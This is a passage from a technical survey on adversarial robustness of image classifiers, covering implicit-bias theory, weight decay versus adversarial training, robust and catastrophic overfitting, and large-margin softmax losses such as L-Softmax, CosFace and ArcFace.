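Frei and colleagues removed the restriction to small training sets and proved their result for new examples. Their data consist of $k$ clusters, each with one label, a mean of length $\sqrt{d}$ and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma \le 1$ in each coordinate. The cluster means have to be nearly orthogonal, but the examples within a cluster do not. The training set needs at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, in effect enough to include every cluster, and its size has an upper limit that grows faster than any power of $d$.

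In this setting, every KKT point of the maximum-margin problem classifies new examples well with high probability, even if the network has far more parameters than there are training examples. Also with high probability, a single perturbation of length at most of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2 k)}$ changes the prediction on almost all new examples, where $c$ is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. A network with one neuron per cluster would classify equally well and withstand perturbations of length $\sqrt{d}/8$. The bias toward a large parameter margin thus leads to both good clean accuracy and poor robustness.

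The intuition comes from a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of all cluster means, each multiplied by its label and divided by $d$. This classifier is correct on nearly all examples, with scores of constant size, but its gradient has a component for every cluster and a length of order $\sqrt{k/d}$. An attacker can push along all $k$ components at once, so a perturbation of length only about $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough. In the robust network, only one neuron is active near a given example, so the attacker can use only one component. Frei and colleagues prove that KKT points behave like the linear classifier in this respect, although the networks are not linear.

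The data do not cause the problem. If the clusters are tight, with $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is also accurate on new inputs, and changing its prediction takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d}$.

The conditions of the theorem remain demanding once numbers go into them. Near-orthogonality enters as

$$k\Big(\max_{i\neq j}|\mu_i^\top\mu_j| + 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\ln d + 1\Big) \le \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\ln d + 1}{10}$$

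where $\mu_i$ are the cluster means. For images of CIFAR-10's size, with exactly orthogonal means and tight clusters, this allows at most nine clusters. With $\sigma = 1$, even two clusters need about 1.4 million input dimensions. The proof may well use looser constants than necessary, but as it stands the theorem identifies a mechanism and does not predict how fragile a given image classifier will be. With few clusters, the predicted loss of robustness is also modest, since it grows only as $\sqrt{k}$.

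### A different activation on the same data

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, reply that the outcome depends on the ReLU activation as well as on the training method. They study nearly the same clustered data, with orthogonal cluster centres rescaled to length 1, and replace the ReLU of each hidden neuron with

$$\frac{\max(0,\, w^\top x)^p}{\lVert w\rVert^{p-1}}$$

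For $p = 1$ this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger $p$ multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$, raised to the power $p-1$. With $p = 3$, a neuron aligned with the input keeps all of its ReLU output, and one at an angle of 60° keeps a quarter. The network remains homogeneous, with $L = 2$ as before.

Min and Vidal compare two explicit classifiers for $K$ clusters. In one, the neurons point in the average direction of each class, and in the other, they point at individual cluster centres. When the noise is low relative to the dimension, both are accurate on clean inputs. The class-average classifier can fail against perturbations just longer than $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters. The cluster-centre classifier, with $p \ge 2$, withstands perturbations of up to almost $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$, which is half the distance between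 two centres.

Comparing normalised parameter margins suggests why the choice between the two classifiers would depend on the activation. Suppose that 50 of the 100 clusters belong to each class, and that each classifier must give every cluster centre a logit margin of 1. With ReLU neurons, the class-average classifier needs a squared parameter norm of about 28, while the cluster-centre classifier needs 200. With $p = 3$, a neuron that points in the average direction responds so weakly to each centre that the class-average classifier needs about 1,414, while the cluster-centre classifier needs 200 as before. The two squared norms are equal at $p = 2$. A preference for small parameters therefore favours the fragile class-average classifier when $p < 2$ and the robust cluster-centre classifier when $p > 2$, although comparing two candidates does not show what training will find.

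Min and Vidal conjecture that gradient flow on a sufficiently wide network, started from very small random weights, approaches the class-average classifier for $p = 1$ and the cluster-centre classifier for $p$ from 3 up to some larger value. If $p$ is too large, almost every neuron's output and gradient are close to zero, and training stalls. Their robustness theorem covers only the explicit classifiers. They support the conjecture about training with a partial analysis and experiments, and report that shallow networks with the new activation were also much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets.

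## Weight decay combined with adversarial training

Developers who want a robust network usually rely on adversarial training and keep weight decay as one of its settings. Both affect how much each example influences the decision boundary, but in different ways. A short calculation separates the two effects for a linear classifier.

### A shift and a rescaling

As before, $s(x) = w^\top x + b$ is the score of a two-class linear classifier and $y\,s(x)$ its logit margin. An attacker who may change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$ lowers this margin most by choosing $\delta_j = -\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$, which costs the classifier $\epsilon|w_j|$ in coordinate $j$. Over all coordinates,

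$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,s(x+\delta) = y\,s(x) - \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where the L1 norm $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The loss of margin is the same for every example, so the inner maximisation of adversarial training disappears:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(1+e^{-y_i s(x_i)+\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}\big)$$

The optimal perturbation is a single FGSM step, so against a linear classifier no other attack within the L-infinity bound does better.

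Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, compare this effect with that of weight decay. In the L2 version, the worst perturbation costs $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, and the loss on an example at signed distance $d(x)$ from the boundary becomes

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\lVert w\rVert_2\,(y\,d(x)-\epsilon)}\big)$$

Adversarial training subtracts $\epsilon$ from every distance and so shifts the data towards the wrong side of the boundary. Weight decay leaves the distances alone and reduces $\lVert w\rVert_2$, which makes the loss fall more gently with distance. The influence of an example, the factor $1/(1+e^{\lVert w\rVert(y\,d(x)-\epsilon)})$ in its gradient, shows the difference:

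| Setting | Influence at distance 0.3 | Influence at distance 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm 10 | 0.047 | 0.0025 | 19 |
| Weight norm 10, trained with $\epsilon = 0.25$ | 0.38 | 0.029 | 13 |
| Weight norm 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.5 |

The shift from adversarial training and the smaller norm each make the nearer example count seven or eight times as much as before. After the shift, the nearer example still counts much more than the farther one, whereas the smaller norm makes them count almost equally.

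The penalty $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ is also inside the logarithm, whereas an ordinary L1 penalty is added to the objective. If all examples lie much farther than $\epsilon$ from the decision boundary, the loss flattens out and the penalty has little effect on the weights. If many examples lie within $\epsilon$ of the boundary, the loss is nearly linear for them, and the term acts like an ordinary L1 penalty.

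### Which boundary the combination selects

Without adversarial training, both long gradient descent and very weak weight decay lead to the L2 maximum-margin boundary. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove the counterpart for the adversarial logistic loss, for classifiers without a bias. The direction of $w$ converges to the solution of

$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert_2=1}\;\min_i\;\big(y_i w^\top x_i - \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big)$$

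This is the maximum-margin direction for the training set together with all its allowed perturbations. The theorem assumes that some linear classifier separates this enlarged set. It holds for any constant step size, while an earlier proof needed a step size that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the input dimension.

They use a dataset of two examples, $(0.5, 0.25)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, both of the positive class. Solving the maximisation for three bounds gives:

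| Training bound $\epsilon$ | Direction of $w$ | Smallest L2 distance | Smallest L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| 1/8 | (3, 1) | 0.553 | 0.438 |
| 1/4 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Adversarial training reduces the L2 margin here and increases the L-infinity margin. The argument for clean examples also applies to the shifted margins, so as the L2 penalty coefficient $\lambda$ goes to zero, the penalised optimum tends to the same direction that adversarial training reaches without the penalty.

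The direction converges slowly, with an error that shrinks as $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ with the number of steps $t$. Feng and Paudice show on the two-point dataset with $\epsilon = 1/4$ that this rate is exact in the limit. The direction would still be about 11° off after a million steps and about 8° off after a billion, if the limit formula already held by then. For any bound and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which gradient descent remains a fixed amount above the lowest possible loss, so the loss has no uniform guarantee. Large steps speed up standard training on separable data, but this benefit can disappear in adversarial training.

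With strong weight decay the outcome is different. When the weights are small, the logistic loss is nearly linear, and with equally large classes the objective becomes

$$\ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w^\top\mu - \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

where $\mu$ is half the difference between the two class means. Each weight then has its own solution:

$$w_j = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\mathrm{sign}(\mu_j)\,\max(|\mu_j|-\epsilon,\,0)$$

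For $\epsilon = 0$ this is the nearest-centroid classifier. Adversarial training removes every coordinate in which the class means differ by less than $2\epsilon$, because an attacker could reverse the average difference there, and it shrinks the rest.

### Threes against sevens

Galloway and colleagues tested weight decay and adversarial training on logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s in MNIST. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) had reported 1.6% clean error on this task and 99% error under FGSM with an L-infinity bound of 0.25. Galloway and colleagues set the initial weights to the average 3 minus the average 7, then fine-tuned them with L2 weight decay. Error under the attack fell to 59%, while clean error rose to 4%. Most of the gain came from the initial weights, which already had about 60% error under the attack and 5.2%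 on clean images before any training.

| Training | Clean error | Error under FGSM, bound 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 penalty, started from the class means | 4% | 59% |
| L2 penalty, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 penalty, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | about 4% | about 29% |

At the same clean error, the L1 penalty produces a more robust model than the L2 penalty. The derivation suggests this result, because the L1 norm of the weights determines how far an L-infinity attack can shift a linear model's output. Adversarial training produces a more robust model than either penalty. Gradient masking cannot explain this advantage, because FGSM is the strongest possible L-infinity attack on a linear model.

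Galloway and colleagues nevertheless conclude that weight decay is the better method, because it is stable at every strength and does not tailor the model to one kind of attack. They showed that setting a small number of pixels to white reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance, while the model with L2 weight decay remained reasonably accurate. The strong-penalty formula probably explains this. While the loss is nearly linear, training with $\epsilon = 0.25$ drives to zero the weight of every pixel whose class averages differ by less than 0.5, so the prediction depends on a few pixels. However, the comparison favours the L2 model, because the attacked pixels were those with the most extreme weights in the adversarially trained model and in one with a strong L1 penalty. An attack on the L2 model's own largest weights might have done more damage to it.

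Their evidence of instability is weaker. Adversarial training failed at $\epsilon = 0.5$, but no method could have succeeded there, because with pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of that size can turn every image into the same uniform grey. At smaller bounds, where a linear classifier can classify the whole training set correctly under attack, Feng and Paudice's theorem guarantees that the direction converges, though slowly.

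### A small network on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues used a homogeneous network, in which weight decay again rescales the loss. It had four layers, about 185,000 parameters, and no biases or normalisation layers. They trained it once with L2 weight decay and once without. Each run lasted 250 epochs, the last 200 on PGD examples with a perturbation bound of 8/255.

Under 20-step PGD, weight decay usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points for perturbation bounds below 16/255, and by 6.8 points at most. Above 16/255, the network without weight decay did slightly better, but accuracy had already dropped to around 15%. These experiments added weight decay to adversarial training, so they do not show that weight decay could replace it.

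They also compared the small network with the adversarially trained wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues, which has about 250 times as many parameters. The larger network was more accurate under L-infinity attacks up to a bound of about 40/255, including the 8/255 for which both were trained. When 26% of the pixel values were randomly swapped, the small network was 63.1% accurate and the large one 31.7%. A targeted attack that changed up to 1% of the pixel values of 100 images had similar success rates against the two networks (26.9% and 28.4%). The networks differ in depth, size and normalisation as well as in weight decay, so the swapping result cannot be attributed to weight decay alone.

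Later work supports the worry about unfamiliar attacks more than it supports the proposed remedy. Researchers now train networks against several norms at once, but robustness to all of them together remains low. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists CIFAR-10 networks trained this way. The best of them withstands all three attacks tested (L-infinity, L2 and L1, at bounds of 8/255, 1.5 and 12) on only 37.5% of test images.

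### Robust overfitting

A more common problem in adversarial training appears even when the training and test attacks are the same. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting and observed it on four image datasets. Stopping training at the peak matched the gains of almost all previously published improvements to adversarial training.

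In a typical run from *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of 200 and then declined. The decline was mild when training perturbations were bounded by 2/255 and more severe at 8/255. Wei, Guo and Wang attribute it to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help rule out the classes that lack them, but they also raise the logit of any wrong class that shares them, so a network can lower its training loss further by dropping them.

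*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces the decline to particular training images. Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 models with six robust training methods and found 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that every model misclassified at its peak. The number was 1,559 for a much larger wide residual network, so the difficulty depends on the network as well as the images. In their theoretical model, a network that cannot represent the robust feature of such an image memorises its noise instead, and this noise eventually outweighs the features that generalise.

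The shifted loss explains why weight decay has a limited effect on these images. If an example's distance to the boundary is less than $\epsilon$, its shifted margin is negative and its influence is more than one half, whatever the weight norm. A smaller norm can bring that influence closer to one half and raise the influence of the other examples, but it cannot stop the hard examples from influencing training. The linear formula is only a guide to deep networks, but the experiments of Rice and colleagues are consistent with it. They tried L1 and L2 penalties and data augmentation, and none of these alone improved significantly on early stopping.

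Adversarial distillation can remove the pull towards large logit margins by changing the labels. The network learns to match the probabilities from a robust teacher network, called soft labels, instead of fixed labels. If the teacher gives similar probabilities to several classes for an image, the loss no longer rewards a large logit margin on it. Wei and colleagues cite a gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% with soft labels. But Lee and Chung found that a teacher can make overfitting worse if it is confident about images that its student cannot learn robustly.

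### Tuning the penalty

Weight decay does not cure robust overfitting, but its strength strongly affects robust accuracy. Early papers on adversarial training used coefficients between $1\times10^{-4}$ and $5\times10^{-4}$, often without discussing the choice. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang et al. (2021) compared these settings on CIFAR-10 and found that a slightly different coefficient could lower robust accuracy by more than seven percentage points, while clean accuracy was much less sensitive. The effect was large enough to hide the benefit of a new method or be mistaken for one, so many earlier comparisons between defences were unreliable.

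The recommended weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$ is still common in adversarial training. Plots of two-dimensional slices through the input space showed the decision boundary farther from the data at this value, although a slice cannot show the smallest distance over all directions. The networks used batch normalisation, so weight decay probably worked at least partly by changing the effective step size, and not only by shrinking the logits.

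### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation controls the weights without shrinking them. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, add a second inner maximisation to adversarial training. At each step the algorithm creates adversarial inputs, then looks for a small change $v$ to the weights that raises the loss on those inputs further. It computes the gradient at $\theta+v$ but applies the update to $\theta$:

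$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta+v)\Big)$$

The change to each layer's weights may be at most a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of their norm. This limit grows in proportion to the weights, so scaling up the network does not make the allowed change smaller relative to them.

For a linear classifier without a bias and a single example $x$, the worst $v$ lowers the logit margin by $\gamma\lVert w\rVert_2\lVert x\rVert_2$, as much as moving the input by $\gamma\lVert x\rVert_2$ towards the boundary would. The method therefore shifts the loss, as adversarial training does. In practice, all examples in a batch share the same $v$, so the shift is smaller for most of them. In a deep network, the method favours regions of parameter space where small weight changes do not raise the adversarial loss much.

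S2O, a method by Jin and colleagues, controls the correlations between weights. It is based on a probabilistic bound on robust test error in which the weights are random and centred on their trained values. The bound contains the norms of the layers, which weight decay reduces, and a term that grows when the random weights are strongly correlated. Estimating these correlations directly would take too much computation, so Jin and colleagues approximate them from the network's activations. They compute the average matrix of products between the last layer's input activations, invert it, and rescale the result so that its diagonal entries are 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries, calculated once for clean and once for adversarial inputs. Doubling all the activations does not change this penalty, so it does not act on the size of the logits.

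Jin and colleagues report the following CIFAR-10 results with TRADES as the base method and AutoAttack at the L-infinity bound of 8/255:

| Method | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: robust | Wide ResNet: clean | Wide ResNet: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.9% | 48.6% | 84.0% | 52.7% |
| With weight perturbation | 82.3% | 51.7% | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| With S2O | 84.2% | 49.5% | 85.7% | 54.1% |
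| With both | 83.8% | 52.4% | 86.0% | 55.9% |

Weight perturbation raises robust accuracy by 3.1 and 3.5 points. S2O alone raises it by about one point, and adding S2O to weight perturbation makes no consistent difference. These gains are smaller than the effect of a badly chosen weight-decay coefficient. Jin and colleagues use a coefficient of $5\times10^{-4}$ both with and without S2O when training from scratch on CIFAR-10, so the coefficient does not confound their comparison.

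In one test, the benefit of adding S2O to ordinary adversarial training depended on the attack used for evaluation. Under PGD, raising the penalty's strength from 0 to 0.3 narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 9.6 to 5.1 points and increased test accuracy from 52.8% to 54.2%. Under AutoAttack, however, the same change lowered robust accuracy from 47.1% to 46.5%. Only weaker penalties improved accuracy under both attacks, reaching at most 48.5% under AutoAttack.

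### Single-step training and the collapse of robustness

Computing a multi-step attack for every batch takes a lot of computation, so fast adversarial training uses a single FGSM step, often from a random starting point. This step is exact for a linear classifier, but in a deep network the gradient can change within the allowed bound, and training can make the single step ineffective without moving the decision boundary away from the examples. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, robustness to multi-step attacks disappears, often within one epoch, while accuracy under the training attack stays high.

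Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with random starts and a perturbation bound of 16/255 ended with 80.8% clean accuracy, 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD. When plain L2 regularisation was added, robustness averaged over three runs still vanished late in training.

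The collapsed networks had a few weights far larger than the average of their layer, so Zhao and colleagues penalised these outliers specifically. With $\bar w$ the mean absolute weight of a layer, each weight $w$ in the convolutional layers adds approximately

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-\bar w|}{\bar w}-10\Big)\,|w-\bar w|$$

to the loss. With $\bar w$ held fixed, this term pulls on a weight of $11\bar w$ about 45,000 times as hard as on a weight of $2\bar w$. An L2 penalty pulls only 5.5 times as hard, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the outliers also shrinks the ordinary weights that the network needs. With the outlier penalty all three runs remained stable, and the final network reached 74.8% clean accuracy and 36.2% under ten-step PGD. AutoAttack reduced that to 15.7%. The penalty prevented the collapse, but most of the test images still lay within 16/255 of the boundary or were misclassified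 without an attack.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) measured the collapse every 100 batches on the same architecture, with the usual perturbation bound of 8/255. Within one such interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Images with a small logit margin tended to lose their robustness first. A running average of the weights over recent steps stayed robust throughout. Along the straight line from this average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness.

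The training loss therefore does almost nothing to bring the weights back. Pan gives the example of growth in the last layer, which can mask gradients by enlarging the logits. Weight decay counteracts growth in the weights, but it pulls them towards zero, which need not be the direction of the robust solution. This may be why plain L2 regularisation failed in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than a set amount. He combined it with penalties on the difference between clean and adversarial logits. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs without resets collapsed, but none of the four runs with resets did, and those four averaged 50.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The resets fail with plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts along with the weights.

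## Large-margin softmax and its angular variants

Large-margin softmax losses change the classification loss, unlike weight decay and weight perturbation, which act on the network's parameters. During training they reduce the true class's logit, so the loss becomes small only when the features lie well inside the correct class's region. This enlarges the angular margin, measured in the features just before the last layer.

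### The L-Softmax loss

As before, each logit without a bias term is $z_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k$. The feature length $\lVert h\rVert$ is the same for every class, so the prediction depends only on the angles and the weight lengths. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed L-Softmax, which multiplies the true class's angle by an integer $m$. In this section $m$ is a setting of the loss and not the logit margin. The loss on one example is

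$$-\log\frac{e^{\lVert w_y\rVert\lVert h\rVert\,\psi(\theta_y)}}{e^{\lVert w_y\rVert\lVert h\rVert\,\psi(\theta_y)}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\lVert w_j\rVert\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_j}}$$

with the piecewise function

$$\psi(\theta) = (-1)^k\cos(m\theta)-2k \quad\text{for}\quad \theta\in\Big[\frac{k\pi}{m},\,\frac{(k+1)\pi}{m}\Big],\quad k=0,\dots,m-1$$

The function $\psi(\theta)$ equals $\cos(m\theta)$ for angles up to $\pi/m$. Beyond that point $\cos(m\theta)$ would rise again, and the loss would fall as features moved away from their own class. The alternating sign and the term $-2k$ join the pieces into one continuous curve that falls from 1 at an angle of zero to $1-2m$ at $\pi$. With $m=1$, the piece $k=0$ covers the whole range from 0 to $\pi$, so $\psi(\theta)=\cos\theta$ and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

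Suppose two classes have weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ of equal length, 90° apart, and a feature of class 1 lies between them, so its angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to the two vectors add up to 90°. Ordinary softmax classifies the feature correctly if $\theta_1<\theta_2$, that is, if it lies within 45° of $w_1$. L-Softmax with $m=2$ requires $2\theta_1<\theta_2$, which puts the feature within 30° of $w_1$. The same holds for class 2, so if training succeeds, a 30° sector between the classes remains empty. In general, the empty sector covers a fraction $(m-1)/(m+1)$ of the angle between the weight vectors. With $m=4$ it covers 54° of the 90°, and each class has to stay within 18° of its weight vector on the side facing the other class.

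Liu and colleagues apply the stricter condition only in training. At test time they use the ordinary logits, so the decision boundary is still at 45°.

If the weight vectors differ in length, the classes get different angles. With $w_1$ twice as long as $w_2$, ordinary softmax gives class 1 the first 63° of the angle between them and class 2 the remaining 27°. L-Softmax with $m=2$ narrows these to 36° and 21°. The empty sector between the classes is still about 32° wide, but a network can widen one class's share by lengthening its weight vector, without moving any features.

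Liu and colleagues tested the loss on clean images. They used the same convolutional network with each loss and a weight-decay coefficient of $5\times10^{-4}$. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Clean test error | Softmax | $m=2$ | $m=3$ | $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 0.32% | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.05% | 7.73% | 7.66% | 7.58% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 6.50% | 6.01% | 5.94% | 5.92% |
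| CIFAR-100 | 32.74% | 29.95% | 29.87% | 29.53% |

L-Softmax achieves most of its gain at $m=2$. On CIFAR-10, augmenting the training data with random crops and mirror images reduces the gain at $m=4$ from about 1.5 points to 0.6. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that the loss reduces overfitting, since augmentation also reduces overfitting and leaves less room for improvement. Their ordinary softmax network also had a very low training error on CIFAR-100 but a higher test error than the L-Softmax networks.

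### Why a large m is hard to train

L-Softmax has more trouble converging than ordinary softmax when there are very many classes, as in a face dataset with over 10,000 people. The formula for $\psi$ suggests one reason. At the start of training, a feature vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to every weight vector. At 90° and $m=4$, the true class's logit is $-3\lVert w_y\rVert\lVert h\rVert$, while the others are about zero. The slope of $\psi$ with respect to the angle is also zero at 90° for every even $m$, so the true class's term doesn't turn the feature towards $w_y$. It only shortens the feature, which brings all the logits closer to zero. The other classes' terms still push the feature away from their own weight vectors, so training still progresses, but it starts slowly.

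Liu and colleagues get around this by blending in the ordinary logit:

$$z_y = \lVert w_y\rVert\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\lambda\cos\theta_y+\psi(\theta_y)}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a blending weight, not the weight-decay coefficient. Training starts with a very large $\lambda$, which makes the loss almost the same as ordinary cross-entropy, and then gradually reduces $\lambda$. Ideally $\lambda$ would reach zero, but in practice it stops at a small positive value.

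The remaining value of $\lambda$ weakens the margin considerably. In face recognition, developers typically used $m=4$ and lowered $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 5. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) estimates that this is roughly equivalent to $m=1.5$ without blending. In the example with weight vectors 90° apart, the blended loss requires a feature to lie within about 34° of its class's weight vector, compared with 18° without blending.

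*SphereFace Revived* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) offers a later remedy that changes only the gradient. It writes the target function as $\cos\theta-\Delta(\theta)$, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the margin lowers the cosine. The method includes $\Delta$ in the loss but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The target function's slope with respect to the angle is then that of the plain cosine, which is steepest at 90°.

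### Normalising the weights: A-Softmax

*SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) removed the weight lengths from the loss. Its A-Softmax (angular softmax) sets the biases to zero and every $\lVert w_k\rVert$ to 1, so the true class's logit becomes $\lVert h\rVert\,\psi(\theta_y)$, with the same $\psi$ as in L-Softmax, and the others become $\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_j$. The prediction then depends only on the angles, and a network can no longer favour a class by lengthening its weight vector, as tended to happen in ordinary training for classes with more examples.

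The loss was designed for face recognition, where a system has to compare people who were not in the training set. The system measures the angle between the feature vectors of two photographs, which should always be smaller for photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. For two classes, Liu and colleagues derive that the loss enforces this only if $m\ge 2+\sqrt3\approx 3.73$, so they use $m=4$. With weight vectors 90° apart, features of one class may then lie up to 18° from their weight vector on the side facing the other class and up to 30° on the far side. Each class therefore spans at most 48°, less than the 54° gap between the classes.

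On a standard test with pairs of face photographs, normalising the weights of a four-layer network raised accuracy only from 96.4% to 96.6%. Adding the margin with $m=4$ raised it to 98.2%.

### Normalising the features: AM-Softmax, CosFace and ArcFace

A-Softmax does not fix the length of feature vectors, so once a feature meets the stricter condition, lengthening it still lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing any angle. *SphereFace Revived* calls this a trivial way to reduce the loss and uses it to explain why ordinary softmax separates classes without producing a large angular margin. The next losses therefore also rescale every feature vector to a fixed length $s$.

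AM-Softmax (additive margin softmax) combines this with a simpler margin. It subtracts a constant from the true class's cosine:

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The slope of the target function is the same as without a margin, so the network trains with a fixed $m$ from the beginning and needs no blending. Normalisation is essential. Wang and colleagues point out that without it, subtracting $m$ need not produce an angular margin, because a network with unconstrained vector lengths can make up for any constant by enlarging its logits.

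In the face experiments, a 20-layer network had to find the right person among a million other photographs. It succeeded in 45.3% of cases when trained with ordinary softmax, 67.4% with A-Softmax, and 72.5% with AM-Softmax at $m=0.35$. At $m=0.5$ the rate fell slightly, to 71.6%.

*CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same loss under the name large margin cosine loss, and most later work calls it CosFace.

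### The role of the scale

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for softmax. With ten classes and $s=1$, even a feature with a cosine of 1 to its own class and −1 to all the others would get a probability of only 45% for that class, so the loss could never become small. With $s=30$, the value that AM-Softmax uses, this limit practically disappears.

With two classes the loss simplifies to

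$$\log\big(1+e^{-s(\cos\theta_y-\cos\theta_j-m)}\big)$$

With two classes, the AM-Softmax loss has the same form as the loss of a linear classifier under adversarial training, $\log(1+e^{-\lVert w\rVert(y\,d(x)-\epsilon)})$, with the scale $s$ replacing the weight norm and the margin $m$ replacing the attack bound $\epsilon$. However, adversarial training shifts distances in input space, whereas AM-Softmax shifts differences between cosines in feature space.

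The scale therefore controls how strongly hard examples influence the gradient relative to easy ones, as the weight norm does. Take $m=0.35$ and two examples whose cosine differences are 0.2 and 0.5. With $s=30$, the harder example has 90 times as much influence as the easier one, but with $s=5$ it has only about twice as much. The scale is hard to learn during training because almost all cosine differences are smaller than $m$ at the start, and for these a larger $s$ raises the loss. When the scale was a learned parameter, it did not grow and the network converged very slowly, so AM-Softmax uses a fixed scale.

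The logarithm never reaches zero, so examples that already exceed the margin still have some influence on training. Li, Nai and Wang (2021), in *Real Additive Margin Softmax for Speaker Verification*, argue that AM-Softmax is therefore not real max-margin training. Their corrected loss uses a true margin function and consistently did better than AM-Softmax on three speaker-recognition datasets.

### The four target logits compared

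*ArcFace* (Deng, 2018) adds the constant $m$ to the angle instead of subtracting it from the cosine, which gives the target logit $s\cos(\theta_y+m)$. On a unit sphere, the angle between two points in radians equals the length of the arc between them, so the margin is the same arc length for every example.

The next table compares the losses for a feature 40° from its class's weight vector. The last three columns give each margin as an added angle, which is how far the feature would have to turn away from its class to lower the ordinary cosine as much as the margin does. For A-Softmax, CosFace and ArcFace, the table uses the typical margins listed in *ExpFace* (Zheng, 2025).

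| Loss | Target logit | Value at 40°, without the lengths or $s$ | Added angle at 10° | At 40° | At 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $\lVert w_y\rVert\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta$ | 0.77 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| L-Softmax, $m=2$ | $\lVert w_y\rVert\lVert h\rVert\,\psi(\theta)$ | 0.17 | 10° | 40° | 80° |
| A-Softmax, $m=1.7$ | $\lVert h\rVert\,\psi(\theta)$ | 0.37 | 7° | 28° | 56° |
| AM-Softmax or CosFace, $m=0.4$ | $s(\cos\theta-m)$ | 0.37 | 44° | 29° | 23° |
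| ArcFace, $m=0.5$ | $s\cos(\theta+m)$ | 0.36 | 29° | 29° | 29° |

At 40° the last three losses are almost identical, but they differ in which examples get the largest angular margin. L-Softmax and A-Softmax apply a small margin to features that are already close to their class and a large one to features that are far away, which is another reason they are hard to train. CosFace applies a larger angular margin to the close features than to the distant ones.

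ArcFace's target logit wrongly rises with the angle $\theta$ beyond about 151°, because $\theta+m$ then exceeds 180°. In practice, features almost never lie that far from their own class.

### Kobayashi's regulariser and two designs of 2025

Cross-entropy already contains a margin of its own, as Kobayashi, in *Large Margin In Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss*, shows by rewriting it. If $z_*$ is the largest logit among the wrong classes, then

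$$\mathrm{CE} = \log\big(1+e^{\,z_*-z_y+\rho}\big),\qquad \rho=\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\,z_j-z_*}$$

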